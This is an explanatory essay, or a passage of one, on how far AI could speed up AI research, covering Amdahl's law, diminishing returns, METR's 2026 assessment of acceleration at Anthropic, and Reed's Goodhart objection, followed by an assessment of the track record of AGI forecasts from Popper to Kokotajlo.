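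Better software has driven much of recent progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Together these multiply to roughly 11-fold a year, and software contributed a little under half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Software is also the only one of the three that AI researchers inside a data centre could speed up quickly, since the other two depend on chip factories and investors.

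### Amdahl's law

An idea for better software needs testing, and tests use computing power. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, shows how much this holds progress back. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 70% of a project and experiments 30%. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307 of its original time, so it is about 3.3 times as fast. Thinking now accounts for only 2% of the remaining time, so even instantaneous thinking would speed up the project very little. If experiments also become three times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.007 = 0.107 of its original time, so it is about 9.3 times as fast.

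A drug company can't easily make a year-long trial three times faster, but an AI company can speed up its experiments by buying more chips, writing more efficient training code and stopping hopeless runs early. If a new method trains the same model with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests of that model. But researchers usually want to know what works on the newest and largest models, which cost more each year.

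Amdahl's law also assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of experimentation. But researchers who think faster may plan more carefully and run fewer tests. Economists often model this kind of substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has applied a version to AI companies in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. The table compares this formula with Amdahl's law when computing power stays fixed.

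| Thinking, or research labour, multiplied by | Speed-up under Amdahl's law (70% thinking) | Speed-up under Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | about 2,000 |

The formulas give nearly the same result for a tenfold gain but vastly different results for a millionfold one, and nobody has data on research at that extreme. Reasoning can't replace every experiment, since even a perfect reasoner needed ten to find the right compound among 1,024, so Cobb–Douglas may overestimate the later gains. But most laboratories probably run far more experiments than the minimum, so Amdahl's law may underestimate the first large gains.

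### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Another limit, besides chips, is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

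A simple model shows what this could mean for AI that does its own research:

g = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given set of chips, and g is the growth rate of A. R is the amount of research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers don't produce twice as much when they duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

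With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows because A keeps rising while R stays constant. If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

Let λ be 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up. If β is 0.7, each doubling takes 2^0.1, or about 1.07, times as long, so progress slows down. Suppose the first doubling takes three months.

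| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings 1 to 10 | 22 months | 42 months |
| Doublings 11 to 20 | 11 months | 84 months |
| All later doublings | 11 months in total | No limit to the time |

The first column shows hyperbolic growth, which no real program could sustain for long. The first row matters more for forecasts. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and they take between two and three and a half years whether progress speeds up or slows down. At the recent pace of threefold a year, the same gain would take more than six years. Diminishing returns strong enough to rule out an explosion could therefore still allow a few years of very fast progress.

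The ratio λ/β determines which column applies. It is above 1 in the first and below 1 in the second. If growth has been steady, the ratio can be estimated by dividing the number of times the technology has doubled by the number of times research effort has doubled. Since the early 1970s, chip density has doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers has grown 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives a ratio of nearly 5. These figures are the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but they also imply that growth would have been explosive if denser chips had supplied their own researchers in proportion to their density.

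For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and his co-authors calculate that research effort must double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Income per person rises by perhaps 30% in that time, so the ratio is well under 1.

AI software could resemble either case. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data, or from a few changes that help only when companies train with more computing power. If so, AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would have less room to improve software than the historical trend suggests.

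### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a similar model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking.

To account for limited computing power, Davidson and Houlden hold the number of chips fixed, so all further progress has to come from software. They also assume that 900 times as much thinking makes software progress only 2 to 32 times as fast at first, because the AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments. After that, the pace depends on a ratio equivalent to λ/β. Their range for this ratio is 0.4 to 3.6, and the median, 1.2, is the ratio in the first column of the table above. The last input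 is how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit.

They ran the model many times with different values from these ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the gains from additional chips. Three years before GPT-6 Astra, the leading model was GPT-4, so the likelier outcome is roughly another jump of that size in under twelve months.

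Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these results depend heavily on guesswork. Holding chips fixed is cautious, because companies would keep buying them. But the estimate assumes that AI research is already fully automated, and doesn't show when or whether that will happen. Progress speeds up a great deal in most of their runs, but only a minority produce anything like a decade of progress in a year, so the results are less extreme than what either side usually claims.

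### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

People still direct AI research, and measuring how much AI helps them has proved difficult. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026, but calls its newer data "very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It had cut participants' pay, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

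Company figures are much higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the model Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, the eightfold increase implies that AI has more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree with his calculation.

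AI can make a company's researchers much more productive without making its progress much faster. If AI quadruples the speed of the slowest step, the next slowest step then limits the pace. So the more useful measurement is how fast the company's models are improving.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts that measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and did not try out the unreleased models itself.

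The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

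The confidence interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also been improving relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

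Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. He thinks the newer internal models rule that out. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR, which has a good record, agreed to the redactions and reported them, but its judgement can't replace the data.

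### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

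The best objection to the 80% figure is that more experiments need more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when researchers become more productive, their company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the computing power for training, which METR ruled out. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli finds that such an increase would cut AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

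This claim is based on Anthropic's incentives rather than a published record of its actions. But if Tadepalli is right, the loop is less self-contained than it looks. AI would supply the ideas and code while the company added chips so that experiments could keep up, and it can add chips only as fast as factories make them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion from the same finding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling a company's overall progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' output. The calculation has three steps:

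1. Software is only one source of progress. If growth in training compute stays the same, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because METR's estimate is uncertain.
2. Research labour is only one input to software. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in software is the square root of the increase in labour, so labour has to rise 4-fold to 9-fold.
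3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to rise further just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in total, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed in the outside world. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal emoji polls. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect there. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without agents, the agents multiply each person's work by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues. Still, with figures as far apart as 1.7 and 12, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

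Cotra warns in her essay's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. Amdahl's law gives this some support. If AI does half the work almost instantly, research goes twice as fast, and if AI does 90% of it, research goes ten times as fast. The largest gains could therefore come as AI takes over the last steps that humans do.

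But automation can provide that boost only once. After AI has taken over every step, the pace depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find and how many chips are available to test them. We can't infer the ratio λ/β under full automation from one doubling of speed observed while people still run the research.

### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help, which is closer to the last human steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

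| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Watching training runs for problems | Not given | 79% (August–October 2026) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | Not given | 25% (August–October 2026) |

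These estimates cover the work that researchers chose to delegate, whereas METR's time horizons come from a fixed set of test tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate improvement in the models. Researchers could have raised the rate by learning what agents are good at, or lowered it by trusting them with harder work.

Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but agents are still far from working alone because research consists of many tasks that depend on one another. If a project needed five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, the agent would complete all five about 2% of the time. The same agent can be very useful if a person repairs its failures, which fits METR's account of AI that mostly helps people do research. The low score for writing code that runs models is also a reason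 not to treat AI research as one skill. People would remain essential if agents became perfect at watching training runs but stayed poor at writing that code.

### Reed's objection

These measurements leave open whether AI that is very good at AI research would be good at anything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that it probably wouldn't be, at least not quickly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he expects this to produce machines that score better and better on a company's tests without becoming much more capable outside the company.

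Reed first claims that AI gets good at what it can practise. One company that sells training tasks describes an engineer spending a week fixing a single failure in a leading model. To Reed, progress through fixes like this doesn't look like the growth of one general ability, and he sees no reason why it would become general once AI starts making the fixes.

Reed then argues that for most work the practice material doesn't exist. Programming is an exception, because the internet is full of code. For other jobs, the internet mostly has descriptions of the work and advice about it. Learning to manage a company from that material is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect one can't learn from data nobody has collected. Reed admits that his claim about what data companies hold is partly a guess.

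Reed doubts that AI companies could simulate the missing experience, because the machines would have no way to tell whether a simulation was realistic. He notes that on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The problem is worse in markets because, as Hayek argued, nobody knows what customers will want until they have the chance to buy it. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks perfecting a strategy, but within five minutes of play it has almost nothing to do with what is happening.

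Reed concludes that general superintelligence will require putting AI to work throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive. He thinks superintelligence is possible, and he doesn't expect the world to look normal in fifty years.

### How a proponent could answer

Human beings are the obvious counterexample to the claim that every skill needs its own practice. Human brains evolved to solve problems such as finding food and getting along with neighbours, yet people later designed aircraft and proved theorems. They had to learn these skills, but they didn't need a separate evolved ability for each. Reed replies that human brains evolved in response to a wide variety of problems, which a data centre wouldn't provide. This shows that a learning method needs variety, but not that it needs practice in every profession.

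AI researchers can also test for general learning without access to every profession. They can develop a method on one set of problems and test it on another set they held back. ARC-AGI-3 works much like this, using unfamiliar games. Four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra was learning these games in fewer actions than most people. This weakens Reed's argument against AI being able to learn on the job, though nobody has shown that the ability carries over to running a company.

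The argument about markets relies on too high a standard, because a superintelligence could succeed in a market without simulating it. Players of the board game Twilight Imperium can't simulate a game in advance, but one of them still wins. A machine would only need to adapt better than the other players during the game. Similarly, a new chief executive doesn't know what customers will want next year, and a machine that knew no more at the start could still do better, though it would have to wait for customers to respond.

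Reed has a stronger argument about choosing what to aim for. If AI could design good training tasks, patching one failure at a time might be quick, because thousands of agents could each do in an hour what takes an engineer a week. But models have so far failed at a similar job, designing evaluations for METR. An automated laboratory with that weakness would be excellent at raising scores without being good at judging which ones mattered. METR's finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast has the same limitation, because the public part of it relies on benchmarks with clear answers. Progress on problems whose answers can't be checked quickly would be much stronger evidence against Reed.

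A proponent can also accept most of Reed's conclusion and still expect AGI soon. AI companies sell their models to businesses, which find failures that no laboratory would have thought to test for, and some of those customers will agree to share data. The limits Reed describes would then determine how quickly AI becomes good at each kind of work, but progress could still be fast. Reed's argument applies best to models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff already use models that the public can't, and those models get most of their practice on the work of an AI company.

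## Can the date of AGI be predicted, and who has predicted better so far?

People who disagree about how far AI can speed up AI research usually also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Some sceptics object to giving any date, because they think that AGI depends on knowledge nobody has yet and that nobody can predict new knowledge.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

Karl Popper made this argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against thinkers who claimed to know where history was heading. He believed he had refuted them "for strictly logical reasons", a phrase that Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes from the preface. His argument starts like this:

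1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper was thinking mainly of Marxists, but as Mises Wire points out, his argument would count against anyone who claims to foretell history. *AGI isn't close*, an essay that draws on Popper and David Deutsch, treats fears about AGI as the same kind of prophecy.

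The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the second step, which is the important one, with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub. The speaker has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

This is a good argument against stating a future idea in advance, but predicting a date doesn't require stating the idea. The same person could have correctly predicted that people would soon move heavy loads more easily without having any idea of the wheel. Chipmakers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing which inventions would keep it going. METR's time horizon forecasts also cover how long a task AI will be able to finish by some date, but not what will make that possible. Popper himself accepted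 that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions.

He did warn against confusing "contingent trends" with "immutable laws", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* puts it. A trend can last for centuries and then stop within a few years when the conditions behind it change. One well-known AI forecast went wrong in roughly this way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, partly from trends in spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. According to a later review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Cotra was close on spending and prices but badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of 30%. Over five years, the actual rate multiplies efficiency by 243 and the expected rate by less than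 four. The error was in the part of the forecast that depended most on new knowledge, but it made AI look further away than it was.

Whether anyone can predict the date of AGI depends on whether present trends lead to it. If Deutsch is right that somebody must first explain how minds create explanations, no existing trend measures how close anyone is. Popper's argument that future knowledge can't be predicted then counts against people who are confident that AGI is far away as much as against those who are confident that it is near. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

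### Brock's five obstacles

Mike Brock, who argued that AI can't be general unless it learns while it works, expressed his doubts as a probability. On the site Notes from the Circus, he lists five things that large language models would need to become AGI, estimates the chance of each within about five years, and multiplies the five probabilities. He also gives a more generous set of estimates. The last column below illustrates what happens if solving one problem makes the next one easier.

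| Obstacle | Brock's estimate | Brock's generous estimate | Illustrative chance, if AI has overcome the obstacles above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous learning in the largest models | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Catastrophic forgetting | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Monitoring its own reasoning | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Energy efficiency | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Making everything work together | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| **All five** | **0.6%** | **10.6%** | **6.1%** |

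Brock gives 1.4% as the product of the first column, but that is the product of only the first four numbers, so he seems to have left out the fifth. The generous figure of 10.6% is calculated correctly, and he concludes that the chance is between 1% and 15%.

Although the slip makes Brock's figure too high, his method probably makes it too low. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each number is the chance of overcoming an obstacle *given that AI has already overcome the others*. Brock acknowledges that some of the obstacles may be related, but multiplies his original estimates anyway. Forgetting, for example, is one of the main reasons models can't learn continuously, so a company that had solved continuous learning would probably have solved most of the forgetting problem too. The illustrative numbers in the last column give a result more than ten times Brock's.

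Uncertainty about the difficulty of AI research has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, so that each of five obstacles has an 80% chance of being overcome, or hard, so that each has a 20% chance. The chance of overcoming all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, in the easy case and close to zero in the hard case, which averages to 16%. Multiplying the average chance for each obstacle, 50%, five times as if the obstacles were independent gives only 3%, about a fifth of that.

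In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver made this kind of calculation about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. He listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first few stages is more likely to survive the rest.

Brock's list also assumes that every item is necessary. The ARC-AGI-3 results make this doubtful for continuous learning, since GPT-6 Astra learned new games without any change to its weights. On the other hand, he may have missed obstacles, each of which would lower the product. His calculation is a reason to think several things have to go right, but the final percentage means very little.

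### Less than one in a thousand

In October 2025 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum made the much stronger claim that the chance of AGI by about the end of 2032 was well below 0.1%. The contributor compared it with the chance of Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, winning the American presidency.

The definition of AGI was unusually strict. A system had to match people in reliability, adaptability, creativity and how few examples it needs to learn from. That makes a low estimate easier to defend but less relevant to the forecasts, because a machine could automate most AI research while still needing more examples than a person does.

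Much of the author's evidence is now out of date. The author wrote that language models had never made a novel scientific discovery, were terrible at acting as agents, and would fail at a video game they had never seen. AI has since helped prove several famous conjectures, and METR has found that agents can finish technical tasks that take people about a week. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and that the model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Models trained on the internet already know about Pokémon, so Astra's success at the new games in ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence against the claim about unseen games.

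The author also relied on the METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), METR's follow-up found that AI made programmers 4 to 20% faster. METR thought this was an underestimate, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it.

Other claims have held up better. People still learn many things from far fewer examples than AI does, and the best models are much less reliable than a good employee. The author also cited a survey in which about three quarters of AI experts thought scaling up present methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey doesn't support an estimate of 0.1%, because people can call something unlikely and still give it a 10% chance, as one reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed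 out.

The author's own statements don't support the estimate either. The author claimed to be at least 95% confident in it. If there is a 5% chance that the estimate is wrong, and AGI would then have just a 10% chance of arriving in time, that adds 0.5%, five times the estimate's 0.1% maximum. In the discussion that followed, the author also cited Deutsch's view that predicting new science amounts to creating it, and said that no one can know what new science will bring, which leaves no basis for odds of a thousand to one.

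One reader argued that language models had gone from an obscure paper or two in 2018 to passing doctoral exams seven years later. The author replied that they still weren't AGI. That is true, but it doesn't make another seven years of surprising progress nearly impossible.

### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts recorded years ago allow a fairer comparison. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

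| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

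The results in all four rows depend on how fast AI improved, so they count as little more than one surprise. Multiplying the rows would make the experts look about 65 times as credible as the superforecasters, but it would repeat Brock's mistake. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

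AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but AI did it in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes the survey and scores forecasts from the previous 18 months. Early in 2025, Todd had written that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. Even so, he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

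But Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he was right.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

The best-known successful forecast is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026, and predicts that companies will spend over $100 million to train a model, then let models write notes to themselves before answering, then organise them into "bureaucracies" of cooperating agents. All of this happened, and Kokotajlo got most of the dates about right.

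Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right" before listing some exceptions. A more systematic check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. By its yearly figures, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. These numbers are rough, because the grader spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, but they are still impressive for such detailed predictions.

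Kokotajlo discussed his wrong predictions with Collier (2026) in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda to split Americans into separate versions of the internet, and companies to build new chip factories faster than they did. Collier suggested that people with short timelines underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had also wrongly predicted there would be no self-driving cars and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He admitted that he had been lucky with some of the exact years.

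A forecaster can look skilled through luck, because people notice forecasts that come true. If a hundred people had written detailed scenarios in 2021, one would probably have looked prophetic by 2026 even if none had special insight. Kokotajlo's later forecasts are a better test, since people were already watching him when he made them.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated that its measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. A July update raised this to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70 to 90%. They were grading their own work, but they published the misses, such as a forecast of 85% on a test of software repair where AI scored 74.5%. The revenue forecast was too low. Todd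 notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The group also revises its forecasts, which are separate from the scenario. The table gives each author's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first two rows come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the third comes from their August update.

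| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and this group had moved its dates later during 2025. But Kokotajlo's median moved about two years in eight months, so none of these dates is precise. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up from it that their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance, even on its most aggressive settings, and they moved their dates earlier again. Their model failed in November in the same direction as the superforecasters had, and most of the correction depends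 on a single report whose evidence outsiders can't fully check.

### Predictions that failed

Bold forecasts about AI look better over the past two years than over the longer record. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, but hospitals were still hiring radiologists nine years later. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some other companies, but it wasn't true of code in general. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic had also expected AGI by now.

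Sceptics have instead underestimated AI progress. Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that making neural networks bigger would not give them real understanding and that they needed to be combined with older, symbolic methods. GPT-4 appeared a year later. Neural networks did most of the work of finding the proofs in AI's mathematical successes of 2026. Marcus can point out that these successes relied on Lean, a symbolic system, but Lean only checked the proofs. Todd recalls that in 2025 Marcus also called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy".

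Bold forecasters have therefore predicted AI's test performance well, but have been less accurate about its effects in hospitals, factories and politics. Sceptics have mostly predicted those effects well and underestimated test performance.

### From test scores to superintelligence

A good record of predicting AI capabilities is some evidence about superintelligence, but less than it seems. To illustrate, we can assign hypothetical starting probabilities to three possibilities and assume that the results of 2025 and 2026 were ten times as likely if AI was going to improve quickly than if it was not.

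| Possibility | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves slowly | 60% | 13% |
| AI improves quickly, but the world changes gradually | 30% | 65% |
| AI improves quickly and soon transforms the world | 10% | 22% |

The high scores make rapid transformation more than twice as likely as before, so a sceptic would be wrong to ignore them. But gradual change is still three times as likely as rapid transformation. The scores don't change that ratio because they were equally likely under both possibilities.

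The tournament results support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. One question still open is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

When Collier asked how much his record should count in favour of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo said "not zero, but not infinite either". He explained that the newer scenario covers fewer years but contains more technological revolutions, including completely new designs and an intelligence explosion. Similarly, *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name predicting superintelligence, can grade the essay's claims about benchmarks and revenue but not yet its intelligence explosion,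 which it marks as "pending".

### Who benefits from the forecasts?

Some critics think motives explain AGI forecasts better than the evidence does. The academic James O'Sullivan argued in 2025 that talk of superintelligence gives a few companies authority over the future and distracts from the harm AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that hype helps companies sell products and justify replacing workers. They think people who promise a machine utopia and people who warn of a machine apocalypse spread the same myth. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, MIT Technology Review journalist Will Douglas Heaven calls AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory" and writes that it props up the profits of some of the world's most valuable companies.

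AI executives do have a financial interest in predicting that AGI will arrive soon. Brock thinks that companies will struggle to justify their present investment unless something close to AGI arrives by 2028 to 2030. This is a good reason not to take an executive's word for a date, but it isn't a reason to think the date is wrong.

Todd's scoring makes it possible to estimate how much to discount company leaders' forecasts. He found that they were slightly too optimistic: what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen months. Superforecasters and academic researchers had much less to gain, but they underestimated progress by a larger margin. Ignoring the companies would therefore have made forecasts worse over these 18 months. However, AI advanced quickly during this period, and the same discount would not have made Simon's prediction accurate.

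Motives also vary more than the argument suggests. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth so that he could criticise the company. Sceptics can have financial interests too, and Brock says he has bet against the companies' valuations. If both promises of AGI and warnings about it count as marketing, nothing an AI company's employees say could count against the theory.

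Mind Matters takes Heaven's comparison of AGI to a conspiracy theory to mean that believers ignore evidence against their view. That describes some enthusiasts, but not the AI Futures Project, which moved its predicted dates later when progress was slower than it expected.

In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is able to build a superintelligence. He was replying to several Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. His objection is more useful than one about the companies' motives, because events can show whether he is right about what they can build.

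### Speed and direction

Dan Williams tries to say what a sceptic can still reasonably believe after the events of 2026. He rejects several familiar kinds of scepticism, such as calling language models fancy autocomplete, denying that they can do things they already do, and assuming that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. To him, the forecasting record also seems to favour the people he affectionately calls crazy.

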